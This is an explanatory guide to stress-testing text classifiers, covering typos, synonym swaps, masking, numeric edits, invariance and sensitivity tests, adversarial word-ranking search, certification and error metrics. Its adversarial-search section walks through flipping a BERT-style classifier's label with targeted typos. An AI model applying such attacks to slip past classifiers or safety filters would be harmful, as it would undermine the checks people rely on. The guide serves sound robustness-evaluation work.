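# How text classifiers are tested with typos, synonym swaps, masked terms and corrupted numbers

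## The three families of perturbation and the answer each one calls for

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one or more labels from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort product reviews into positive and negative or tag medical articles by study design. Developers mostly build classifiers by fine-tuning an encoder or prompting a large language model. An encoder is a network, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that already turns text into useful numerical vectors, and fine-tuning trains it further on labelled examples. Prompting means giving the language model the text and an instruction to pick a label. Developers usually measure the quality of both kinds of classifier by their accuracy on held-out data, which consists of texts set aside from the same source as the training data.

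A test score does not show why a classifier is right. A tester can investigate this by making a perturbation, a controlled change to the input text, and checking whether the prediction changes. There are three families of perturbation. Structural noise alters spelling, casing, spacing or punctuation but leaves the words recognisable. Edits to meaning-bearing words replace a term with another or mask it, either by removing it or by putting a placeholder in its place. Numeric corruption alters a number's value, written form or unit. To interpret the result, the tester needs to know the correct label after the edit, because only some edits should change the classifier's answer.

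### How text reaches the model

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. A common word usually has its own token, while a rare or misspelt word breaks into several fragments. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a catalogue of text perturbations from IBM Research and explains how each edit can disturb this step. A typo splits a familiar word into fragments that rarely appeared in the model's training data. "Hello" and "hELLo" produce different tokens, as do 1000 and 1,000. Replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one also changes the tokens, because the two letters look the same but have different character codes.

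An edit that a reader would hardly notice can therefore be a large change for the model. The number of tokens does not reliably predict the damage, though. Tran lists multiple-choice science questions that a language model answered correctly before a small edit and incorrectly after it. In a question about which item is not a form of precipitation, replacing "of" with "off" changed one model's answer from wind to snow. A swap of this kind can change an answer without changing the token count.

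Preprocessing also affects which tests are useful. If developers convert all text to lower case before tokenising it, as Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues did in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (2020), casing cannot affect the classifier's prediction, so there is no reason to test it.

### Right answers from surface cues

During training, a classifier learns whatever predicts the label, including surface cues, which are words, spellings or formats that go with a label in the training data without being what makes it correct. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) gives a formal definition. Let f(x) be 1 if a text x has some feature and 0 if it does not. Let D be the distribution behind the training data, and D* the ideal distribution of the task that the model is meant to learn. The feature is an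 artifact if f(x) correlates with the label in D but not in D*. D* is hard to sample from, so deciding whether a feature is an artifact takes judgement. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) offers a workable rule for single words, which treats the link between a word and a label as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in assigning the label.

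Held-out data rarely exposes a surface cue, because it comes from the same source and contains the same cue. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) gave an early demonstration in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. A simple classifier trained only on the hypotheses labelled a significant portion of each test set correctly, well above the share it would get by always choosing the most frequent label, even though the task requires the premise. The paper attributes this to the framing of the writing task, which led crowd workers to phrase true, false and undecided hypotheses in recognisably different ways.

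In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) measured how much a classifier can rely on such a cue by planting one. Their classifier had to separate helpful from unhelpful Amazon book reviews. In front of function words such as "the" and "of" they inserted a token that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other half. The classifier scored 81.4% on held-out reviews with the same kind of cue. When the researchers reversed the cue, so that it always pointed to the wrong class, accuracy fell to 11.7%. Random guessing would have given about 50%, so the classifier was relying almost entirely on the token. The set-up encouraged this, because the researchers had corrupted a fifth of the labels, which made the text itself a weaker guide, and they trained only one linear layer on top of a fixed encoder. Their experiment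 with actors' names in film reviews is closer to ordinary text. They tied Morgan Freeman to positive reviews and Adam Sandler to negative ones, and the classifier scored 75.9% on unmodified reviews, 87.0% when the name agreed with the sentiment and 57.4% when it pointed the other way.

A pattern can predict labels in a dataset without a classifier relying on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for this difference. They collected ten surface patterns that predict labels in MNLI, a large inference dataset, then had a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the two sentences. They counted a pattern as used if removing it reliably lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, raised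 the odds of its label tenfold in the data, but neither model depended on it.

The same procedure, applied to film-review sentiment, tested the thirteen word patterns that had enough examples and showed that BERT used none of them as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, because words like "awful" go with the negative label by expressing the sentiment the task measures. The check covers only one model and one training run, but the same reasoning applies to every perturbation that alters a word. A classifier whose output changes when "awful" is removed from a review may be working correctly.

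Surface cues can also lower accuracy when the text states the real evidence explicitly. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) examines a classifier that tags articles by study design. One article on anaesthesia for eye surgery stated that the study was prospective and randomised, but the classifier gave the label for a randomised controlled trial a probability of only 0.452. Ming and colleagues computed a saliency map, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each token contributed, and found much of the weight on words for the medical topic. A saliency map is suggestive at best. They then tested the effect of the topic words more directly by changing them and running the classifier again.

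### What should happen to the label

In a constructed example, a classifier sorts clinical notes into *routine* and *urgent*, and one note reads "Patient takes 5 mg warfarin daily, reports no bleeding". The correct label is *routine*, because 5 mg is an ordinary daily dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient reports no bleeding, which is the drug's main danger.

The correct label for the note "Patient takes 5 mg warfarin daily, reports no bleeding" is *routine*. It stays *routine* if the tester misspells the drug as "warfarni", since any clinician would read past the typo, or writes "five milligrams" for "5 mg". It also stays *routine* if "haemorrhage" replaces "bleeding", though the meaning shifts slightly, because some readers take haemorrhage to mean heavy bleeding and a patient with no haemorrhage might still have a nosebleed. Changing the dose to "50 mg" makes the correct label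 *urgent*, because a tenfold dose of a blood thinner is an emergency. If the tester masks the drug name, the note reads "Patient takes 5 mg [DRUG] daily, reports no bleeding", and the right answer is no longer obvious, because 5 mg is an ordinary dose of warfarin but a dangerous dose of some other drugs.

The table lists these edits and closely related ones. A perturbation is label-preserving if the correct label stays the same and label-changing if a different label becomes correct.

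| Family | Subtype | What changes | Does the correct label survive? | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural noise | Typos | Letters within a word | Yes, while a reader can still recover the word | The prediction hangs on exact spelling |
| | Casing | Capital and small letters | Yes, nearly always | Capitals act as a cue, or unfamiliar tokens hide the word |
| | Spacing and punctuation | Gaps, line breaks, marks | Yes, unless the mark carries meaning, like the point in "5.0" | The prediction hangs on layout |
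| Meaning-bearing words | Synonym swap | A word, for another of the same sense | Usually, but someone has to check | The label hangs on one particular word, or the swap altered the sense |
| | Topic swap | A term, for another of the same type | Yes, if the label does not depend on the topic | Topic words act as a surface cue |
| | Antonym or negation | A word, for its opposite; "no" or "not" comes or goes | Usually not | The model gives the decisive word too little weight |
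| | Masking | A term, for a placeholder or nothing | Only if the rest of the text settles the label | A changed prediction shows dependence on the term, which may or may not be a fault |
| Numeric corruption | Rewritten number | The written form only | Yes | The prediction hangs on how the digits look |
| | Changed value | The quantity | No, if it crosses a line that the label depends on | The model overlooks magnitude |
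| | Changed unit | The unit, with or without a matching change to the number | Yes if the quantity stays the same (5 mg, 0.005 g); otherwise as for a changed value | The model treats the number without its unit |

The fourth column depends on the task as much as on the edit. Ming and colleagues edited a sentence about diet, colorectal cancer and evidence from case-control studies. In one version they replaced "colorectal cancer" with "large intestine cancer", which keeps the meaning, and in another with an advanced bladder tumour, which changes it. Both versions are still about case-control studies, so the study-design label does not change. For a classifier that tags articles by disease, the bladder tumour edit would be a label-changing perturbation.

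Of the perturbations in the table, synonym swaps most often go wrong. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes a test in which a language model marked students' answers that had been altered with typos, scanning errors, inserted words, paraphrases and synonyms. Synonyms reduced the model's reliability the most. But the researchers also observed that the model could mark an answer wrong when the swap had changed its meaning or broken its grammar. In such cases the mark is reasonable and the test is at fault.

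Masking can remove information that the correct label depends on. Ming and colleagues use typed placeholders such as [CHEMICAL] and [DISORDER], which show that a drug or disease was mentioned but not which one. The masked text keeps everything needed to label study design, but not everything needed to label the warfarin note, where a careful reader might well decline to answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applies seven families of edits to school mathematics problems. Six should leave the answer unchanged. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, for instance by leaving out an essential quantity, and the model should refuse or flag the problem. A classifier with only the labels *routine* and *urgent* can do neither, so masking works better as a measure of how much a prediction depended on a term than as a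 pass-or-fail test.

### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

When the correct label after the edit is known, the tester can state in advance what counts as a pass. In the notation used here, x is the original text, x′ is the perturbed text, f(x) is the classifier's label for x, and O(x) is the correct label. An invariance test uses a label-preserving perturbation, such as the typo in "warfarin", so O(x′) = O(x), and the classifier passes if f(x′) = f(x). A sensitivity test uses a label-changing perturbation, such as the 50 mg dose, so O(x′) ≠ O(x), and the classifier passes if f(x′) ≠ f(x).

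This style of behavioural testing goes back to CheckList, a method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They took the idea from software engineering, where testers routinely check what a program does without looking at its code. In particular, they drew on metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for two related inputs without needing to know the right output for either. CheckList arranges tests in a grid, with linguistic capabilities (such as negation, handling of names or robustness to typos) as rows and types of test as columns.

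One column holds minimum functionality tests, which are short, simple sentences with known labels, similar to software unit tests. Their results can differ sharply from held-out accuracy. A fine-tuned BERT correctly classified 91.5% of held-out film-review sentences containing negation, but failed on 74.0% of constructed sentences in which a neutral phrase separated the negation from a positive word. In one example, a passenger says "I don't think", mentions a history with airplanes, and then refers to the "amazing staff".

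The invariance column works as described above, except that Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the prediction changed and its probability also moved by more than 0.1. They replaced place names in tweets to airlines, which should not affect sentiment, and Google's commercial sentiment service failed in 20.8% of cases. The last column holds directional expectation tests, in which the output should move in a known direction or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding a phrase such as "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, but the score from Google's service rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. A sensitivity test, as the term is used here, is the stricter kind of directional test, where the label itself has to change.

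Ribeiro and colleagues also use one edit for both kinds of test. The task is to decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. If the tester replaces a person's name in both questions, the model's answer should stay the same; BERT failed this test 11.8% of the time. If the tester replaces the name in only one question, the two are no longer duplicates. BERT failed this test 35.1% of the time, a higher failure rate that the invariance test alone would have missed.

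Both kinds of test compare predictions with each other, so they can use unlabelled text, such as the airline tweets, and avoid the cost of labelling. But a classifier can pass an invariance test by making the same mistake twice, for example by wrongly labelling the warfarin note *urgent* both before and after the typo. The method also works for prompted language models without much change. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) uses CheckList as the basis for testing models that learn a task from examples in the prompt.

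A more serious weakness of invariance tests is that a classifier that ignores its input passes all of them. If f(x) = *routine* for every x, then f(x′) = f(x) whether the perturbation changes spelling, casing, synonyms or number formats. If 95 notes out of 100 are routine, this classifier also has 95% accuracy, with or without label-preserving noise. Only a sensitivity test exposes it, because it answers *routine* for 50 mg too. A classifier that changes its label after every edit does the opposite, passing every sensitivity test with two labels and failing every invariance test. A pass rate therefore means little unless the tests include both kinds.

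Training a classifier for invariance alone can make it less responsive to edits that change the correct label. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a perturbed text "fickle" if the model changes its prediction although the correct label stayed the same, and "obstinate" if the model keeps its prediction although the correct label changed. They trained BERT on MNLI with random synonym swaps to teach it to ignore them, then attacked it by searching for the most damaging edits. The attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turned wrong, fell from 36% to 11% for synonyms, which test for fickleness, but rose from 56% to 63% for antonyms, which test for obstinacy. With RoBERTa, the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%. Held-out accuracy barely reflected the problem, since BERT scored about 84% with or without the extra training.

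Sensitivity tests have a weakness too, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because replacing a word with its antonym does not always change the correct label. If a sentence says that the weather is great and that everyone should go out and have fun, the speaker is still proposing outdoor activities after "great" is changed to "bad". Similarly, if a dose in a note changes from 5 mg to 6 mg, the note is very likely still routine, and a classifier that keeps its label has not made an error.

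### Other ways to draw the lines

Researchers do not agree on the families, and their choices affect what an average over a family can mean. Tran's catalogue sorts 68 perturbations into 11 families by the part of the input they act on. Its word_level family therefore contains typos, synonyms and number_format, which turns 1000 into 1,000. Changes of case are in a separate character family, and rewritten dates and units are in a normalization family with abbreviations and quotation marks. The remaining families cover layout, padding at the edges of the text, JSON schemas (formal descriptions of structured data), framing sentences, paraphrase, reordered tasks and hidden instructions, and there is a control that returns the text unchanged.

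Tran intends these edits to preserve meaning, with a few flagged exceptions such as the hidden instructions, and checked this with a language-model judge. Even the edit that deletes common function words keeps the negations. The catalogue therefore includes no edits that mask key terms or change doses. A tester can build a large set of invariance tests from it but needs another source for sensitivity tests.

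Other divisions are closer to the one in the table. CheckList puts typos under "Robustness" and synonyms under "Taxonomy". *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), which covers image search rather than classification, groups case, punctuation and keyboard errors as lexical, and synonyms and paraphrases as semantic. Its search rankings stayed fairly similar after lexical edits but differed greatly after semantic ones. An average over Tran's word_level family would combine two such effects in one figure.

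Desai and colleagues group perturbations into spelling errors, text noise and synonyms, and apply each kind both at random positions and to the words that matter most to the classifier. Their spelling errors include homophones, such as "break" for "brake". These are hard for any scheme to categorise because the mistake produces a correctly spelt word with another meaning, so the model receives ordinary tokens. A homophone counts as structural noise as long as the context lets a reader recover the intended word. Tran points out that even the label "typos" doesn't specify the edits, because two studies that both report results for typos may have made quite different changes to the text.

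## Choosing what to change and scoring the result

A test result depends on the kind of edit, which words the tester edits and how the tester counts errors. There are three main ways to choose the edits. Random corruption estimates average behaviour under noise by editing randomly chosen words. Adversarial search estimates the worst case by looking for the edit most likely to change the prediction. Certification is a mathematical proof that no edit in a defined set changes the label.

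### Random corruption

The tester sets a rate, such as one word in ten, then randomly selects that share of the words in each text and edits them. A second draw would select different words, so one run is not enough; Desai and colleagues averaged three runs. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random generator, also helps because anyone with the same seed and software can recreate the same texts. In Tran's tests, every perturbation that did not rely on a language model gave identical output over 20 repeats.

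A robustness result means little unless the rate of perturbation is reported with it. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, applied sixteen kinds of perturbation to medical text. One of their tasks was MedNLI, a clinical version of natural language inference. ClinicalBERT, a BERT model with further training on clinical notes, scored 82.35% on the clean version. Character-level noise lowered this by 6.31 points on average when each text had at most one edit, and by 12.19 points when each had up to four.

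If the tester edits a fixed number of words instead of a fixed share, the length of the texts matters too. SST2, a set of single-sentence film reviews, averages 18 words per text, so eight edits change nearly half the words in a typical sentence. Film reviews in the IMDB dataset average 233 words, so eight edits change about 3% of the words.

### Adversarial search

An adversarial search runs the classifier many times and uses the outputs to decide what to edit next. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for an open-source Python library, divides every attack into four parts:

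- The **goal function** defines success, which for a classifier usually means any wrong label.
- The **transformation** is the kind of edit, such as a letter swap or a synonym.
- The **constraints** rule out unacceptable results, for example by capping the number of edited words or by requiring a replacement to be the same part of speech.
- The **search method** determines which edits the attack tries, and in what order.

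Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, used the same four parts to survey published attacks and observed that many differ in only one part. They also warn against comparing the success rates of attacks that have different constraints. An attack with loose constraints has more edits to choose from, so it succeeds more often but produces worse text. A high success rate may therefore be due more to a permissive rule about synonyms than to a fragile classifier.

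Many searches start by ranking the words by importance. To score word i, the attack removes it, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability of the correct label y has fallen:

I(i) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)

The attack then edits the highest-scoring words first. Suppose a classifier gives the note "Patient takes 5 mg warfarin daily, reports no bleeding" a probability of 0.92 for *routine*. The probability falls to 0.61 without "bleeding", 0.70 without "warfarin" and 0.90 without "daily", and removing any other word changes it less. The attack starts with "bleeding" and tries two typos, which lower the probability to 0.66 and 0.58. It keeps the second and moves on to "warfarin", where the first typo lowers the probability to 0.44. The label is now *urgent*, so the search stops after 13 queries: one for the original note, nine to score its nine words and three to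 try typos. If the label had not changed, the search would have continued until it reached the limit on edits or its query budget, the maximum number of times it may run the classifier.

This ranking needs only the classifier's probabilities. A tester with access to the model's parameters can instead use gradients, which estimate the importance of every word from one forward and backward pass. Roth and colleagues report that earlier work found the two kinds of ranking similarly effective. Both are approximations, because removing a word can leave an odd sentence and a gradient describes only very small changes to the input. The odd sentences also make it harder to use removal as evidence of what a model relies on.

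The warfarin example uses a greedy search, which takes the best edit at each step and never goes back. It can miss a pair of edits that would flip the label together if neither has much effect alone. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partly edited versions of the text at once, but it needs more queries. Genetic algorithms combine edits from a population of versions. None of these methods is guaranteed to find a damaging edit if one exists.

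### Random words against important words

Desai and colleagues used LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, to find the words that most affect a classifier's output. LIME generates many variants of a text with some words missing, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple model to the outputs to rank the words by influence. They tested FastText, a fast classifier built on word vectors, and a Bi-LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. They left stop words such as "the" and "is" unchanged in both random and targeted corruption.

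They first deleted words instead of corrupting them, to check that LIME's ranking was informative. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the full texts and on the texts with eight words deleted. The fourth dataset, DBPedia, consists of encyclopaedia entries sorted by category.

| Dataset | FastText, full text | Random words deleted | LIME's words deleted | Bi-LSTM, full text | Random words deleted | LIME's words deleted |
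|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 86.7 | 76.4 | 71.4 | 89.5 | 76.2 | 70.0 |
| IMDB | 87.3 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
| Yelp | 93.1 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| DBPedia | 96.7 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

For the Bi-LSTM, targeting made a clear difference on every dataset. With one word deleted, its SST2 accuracy was 77.0% if LIME chose the word and 84.7% if it was picked at random. For FastText, targeting hardly mattered outside SST2, and on DBPedia random deletion reduced accuracy slightly more. Desai and colleagues suggest that long texts contain other words that make up for the missing ones. This fits the FastText results, but on IMDB, which has the longest texts of the four datasets, targeted deletion lowered the Bi-LSTM's accuracy by about seven points more than random deletion did.

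The researchers then applied spelling errors, text noise and synonyms to the selected words. In most cases, this exposed more weaknesses than changing randomly chosen words. Their method falls short of a full adversarial search because it ranks the words once, corrupts a fixed number of them and never checks whether a different typo in the same word would have done more damage. The accuracies it produces are therefore weak evidence of how a classifier performs in the worst case.

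### Certification

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed every word in a text to give way to a similar one. Under this rule the median IMDB review has 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test. Jia and colleagues instead calculated limits on what the classifier could output for any of them. Their method, interval bound propagation, came from computer vision, and they extended it to words and to the kinds of network common in language processing. It has four steps:

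1. For each word in the text, list the permitted substitutes, including the word itself. Jia and colleagues started from up to eight near neighbours in a space of word vectors that keeps antonyms apart, and used a language model to filter out substitutes that made the text implausible.
2. The classifier represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. For each position in that list, take the smallest and largest value among the substitutes. The resulting intervals form a box that contains every permitted word.
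3. Carry the intervals through the network layer by layer. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 3, its output lies between 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4.
4. Compare the intervals for the labels. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction.

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, illustrates the last step with two labels. The proof succeeds if the correct label's score lies between 0.3 and 0.4 and the other's between 0.1 and 0.2. If the correct label's score lies between 0.15 and 0.4 instead, the intervals overlap and the proof fails. A failed proof does not mean that a damaging substitution exists, because the intervals are usually wider than they need to be. The box in step 2 contains many points that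 correspond to no word. Interval arithmetic also does not account for how quantities depend on each other. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1, then a − a is always 0, but subtracting the intervals gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer.

Jia and colleagues trained a classifier to keep its own worst-case interval bound low, then attacked their models with an adversarial search. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 8% for an ordinarily trained model, 35% for a model trained on extra texts with substituted words, and 75% for the model trained with interval bounds. These accuracies were measured against the search and don't give the share of texts for which robustness was proved.

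In the same month, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied the technique to typos as well as synonyms. They limited the number of edits per text, for example to three typos. A plain box around the permitted edits would also have covered texts with every character changed at once, so they enclosed them in a tighter shape before calculating the intervals.

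Both groups worked with small networks, and their method is hard to apply to large ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds on BERT became too loose to use because they grow exponentially with the number of layers. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of predictions on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes another approach that works with any model structure. Albarghouthi also mentions randomised smoothing, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

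Whatever the method, a certificate covers only the edits in the defined set, so a typo outside the set may still change the prediction. It also does not establish that the substitutes kept the meaning, which is disputed for synonym attacks. If the set contains a word that changes the correct label, the certificate proves that the classifier's prediction will stay the same when it should change.

### Why search and certification bracket the worst case

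Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier gets right under every permitted edit. Searching for damaging edits gives an upper bound on this share, because every failure found is real but the search may miss others. Certification gives a lower bound, because every certified text is safe but some texts without a certificate are safe too.

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 texts right. A search finds edits that make it misclassify 15 of those, leaving 75, and a certification method proves 60 safe. The worst-case robust accuracy is then between 60% and 75%, with the other 15 texts undecided. A larger query budget for the search might lower the 75%, and tighter intervals in the proof might raise the 60%. The two figures are comparable only if they refer to the same classifier and the same set of edits.

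When the set is small, the tester can avoid the gap by testing every variant in it. Huang and colleagues give the example "you 've seen them a million times .", which has 2,951 possible variants with up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. A computer can run a classifier on all of them, but the number rises steeply with longer texts and more typos, whereas the interval calculation takes only about two passes through the network. Exhaustive testing therefore suits edits with few variants, such as different ways to write "5 mg".

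### Counting the errors

Suppose a tester makes label-preserving edits to 1,000 texts in a two-label task. The classifier labeled 900 of the original texts correctly. After the edits, it gets 90 of those wrong but gets 60 right that it had wrong before.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| **Wrong before** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
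| **Total** | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The same results yield quite different figures, depending on the metric.

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Right before ÷ all texts | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Robust accuracy | Right after ÷ all texts | 870 ÷ 1,000 = 87% |
| Attack success rate | Right before but wrong after ÷ right before | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% |
| Flip rate | Changed predictions ÷ all texts | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% |

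Accuracy falls by only 3 points because the 60 repairs offset most of the 90 new errors. The attack success rate excludes the repairs. The flip rate includes both new errors and repairs, and is the failure rate of an invariance test. When there are more than two labels, it also includes predictions that change from one wrong label to another.

Repairs are also a sign of instability. If a typo in an unimportant word turns a wrong prediction into a right one, the correction does not come from better processing of the text. Tran describes a test that swapped commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", in multiple-choice science questions. Around fifty of each model's answers changed, but the repairs and new errors nearly cancelled out, so the net effect on accuracy was close to zero for every model. The task was not text classification, but any classifier's accuracy can hide changes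 in the same way.

Robust accuracy also has two versions. TextAttack does not attack texts that the classifier already gets wrong, and it counts a text as correct after the attack only if it was correct before and the attack failed. Applied to the table above, this rule gives 810 ÷ 1,000 = 81% instead of 87%. The library's documentation reports an attack on 200 film reviews, of which the classifier originally got 157 right, or 78.5%. The attack made it misclassify 128 of these, a success rate of 81.5%. The other 29 stayed correct, so accuracy under attack was 14.5%. Under this rule, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. A classifier with poor clean accuracy can therefore give few correct answers even when the attack success rate is low, so a report should include both figures.

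None of these figures suits label-changing perturbations. If the dose in the warfarin note rises from 5 mg to 50 mg and the classifier still predicts *routine*, scoring against the old label would count that as correct. A suitable measure is accuracy against the new label, the share of edited texts for which f(x′) = O(x′). This is stricter than a sensitivity test when there are more than two labels, because the prediction has to change to the right label.

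An example from Moradi and colleagues shows the difference. The first sentence of a MedNLI pair mentions mild aortic stenosis on an echocardiogram. The researchers changed the second sentence from saying that the scan showed narrowing of the aorta to saying that it did not. Stenosis means narrowing, so the edit presumably changed the correct label from entailment to contradiction. ClinicalBERT labelled the original pair correctly but labelled the edited pair neutral. If the original label was entailment, the model passed the sensitivity test by changing its prediction, even though the new prediction was wrong.

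### McNemar's test

A fall of 3 points could be due to chance, since another sample of 1,000 texts would give a somewhat different figure. A standard way to check is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It suits paired data, where each text has one prediction before the edit and one after. The test leaves out texts that the classifier got right both times or wrong both times, because they don't affect the change in accuracy. It uses only b, the number of new errors, and c, the number of earlier errors that became correct after the edit.

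If the perturbation had no overall effect on accuracy, a change in either direction would be equally likely, as with a coin toss. In the example there are 150 changes, so one would expect about 75 new errors and 75 repairs. The test measures how far the actual counts are from an even split:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (90 − 60)² ÷ 150 = 6.0

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time, which is below the usual threshold of 5%. With fewer than about 25 changes, the formula's approximation is poor, and the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

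The same fall in accuracy can be weaker or stronger evidence, depending on how many predictions switched between right and wrong. With 40 new errors and 10 repairs, accuracy would again fall by 3 points, but χ² would be 18 and the probability about 0.002%. A test that treated the two sets of predictions as separate samples would give the same result in both cases, because the accuracies would be 90% and 87% each time.

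McNemar's test cannot detect changes that cancel out. With 90 new errors and 90 repairs, χ² is zero even though 180 predictions have changed. For a case like the one Tran describes, the flip rate is the relevant figure. The test also doesn't work for an attack that skips texts the classifier already gets wrong. Such an attack cannot produce repairs, so c, the number of repairs, is zero by design, and it makes no sense to test whether new errors and repairs are equally likely.

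The test also assumes that the texts are independent of each other. Ten misspelt versions of one review are not independent, so a tester who creates several versions of each text should use only one of them or choose a method that accounts for the grouping. The test compares the predictions of a single trained model, so it does not show whether retraining would change the result. Moradi and colleagues checked this separately by fine-tuning each model three more times, and found no significant difference between the scores of the first run and the later runs.

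### Checking that the label survived

All these figures depend on what the correct label is after the edit. In the example with 1,000 texts, suppose 3% of the edits meant to preserve the correct label actually changed it. Up to 30 of the 90 new errors could then be correct answers to the altered texts, and the true attack success rate might be closer to 7% than to 10%.

The most direct check is to ask people. Moradi and colleagues gave a questionnaire with 50 perturbed texts to ten participants who had a medical degree or were studying medicine. The participants judged whether each text was still understandable and meant the same as the original, and the researchers took the majority view.

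| Majority judgement | 30 texts with edits expected to be harmless | 20 texts with riskier edits |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable, same meaning | 87% | 30% |
| Understandable, changed meaning | 3% | 25% |
| Not understandable | 0% | 40% |
| Tie | 10% | 5% |

The first group contained character-level noise and mild word-level edits, such as abbreviations and changes of tense. The second contained deleted words, added or removed negations, reordered words and synonyms. The second group's low score is partly intentional, since adding or removing a negation is supposed to change the meaning. The percentages are also based on few texts, with 26 of 30 (87%) in the first group and 6 of 20 (30%) in the second. The participants agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

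The researchers checked the texts with riskier edits by hand. They corrected labels that no longer fitted and discarded texts that no longer made sense, until they had 200 usable texts for each kind of edit and each dataset. For the milder edits, they used all the software's output. Asking readers for the label is more informative than asking whether the meaning is the same, because the correct label depends on the task as well as the edit.

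Human readers are too slow to check an attack that tries dozens of edits per text, so attacks use automatic scores as constraints. A common constraint is a minimum cosine similarity between vectors representing the original and edited texts, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Other attacks set a maximum edit distance, which is based on the number of character changes, or use a language model to reject text that does not read naturally. None of these scores measures whether the edited text still has the same label. Roth and colleagues note that ordinary word vectors often place antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" close together because they occur in similar contexts. A swap that reverses the label can therefore pass the similarity threshold.

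A language model can act as a judge instead. Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to compare 313 pairs of original and perturbed texts, three times each, and judge whether they had the same meaning. Edits to formatting, padding and conventions such as date styles all had a same-meaning rate of 1.00. The rate was 0.74 for word-level edits, including typos and synonyms, and averaged 0.67 across all perturbations meant to preserve meaning.

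Tran included a negative control, a set of edits that do change the content, because a judge that approved everything would also produce high rates. These edits scored 0.15 on average, which suggests that the judge distinguishes them from edits that preserve the content. Tran also recorded edit distance, to check that high scores were not just the result of barely changing the text. Embedding similarity would have been less useful for this because it was more closely correlated with the judge's verdicts (a rank correlation of 0.57, compared with −0.37 for edit distance) and so added little independent information.

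The judge receives text as tokens, like the models under test, so it may have trouble with altered spelling. Perturbations such as look-alike letters and random capitals scored low, although Tran considers them readable to a person. Their low rates may therefore not reflect a change in meaning. All the rates come from only six original texts, and Tran does not present them as a validated ranking of the perturbations. A tester who borrows an edit from the catalogue still needs to check it on texts from their own task.

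## Typos, casing and other structural noise

Structural noise makes invariance tests easy to produce, since a short script can misspell thousands of texts in seconds. The table lists the common operators, which are rules for turning a clean text into a noisy one. Most examples come from the note "Patient takes 5 mg warfarin daily, reports no bleeding".

| Operator | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
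| Insertion | Adds a character | warfarin → warfaxrin |
| Deletion | Drops a character | warfarin → warfrin |
| Substitution | Replaces a character with any other | warfarin → warfapin |
| Swap | Exchanges two neighbouring characters | warfarin → warfarni |
| Keyboard-neighbour error | Replaces a character with one from an adjacent key | bleeding → bkeeding |
| Common misspelling | Uses an error from a list of mistakes people make | haemorrhage → haemorrage |
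| Case change | Alters capital and small letters | warfarin → WARFARIN |
| Punctuation stripping | Removes marks | daily, reports → daily reports |
| Scanning (OCR) error | Confuses similar shapes, or splits and merges words | warfarin → warfarln, war farin |

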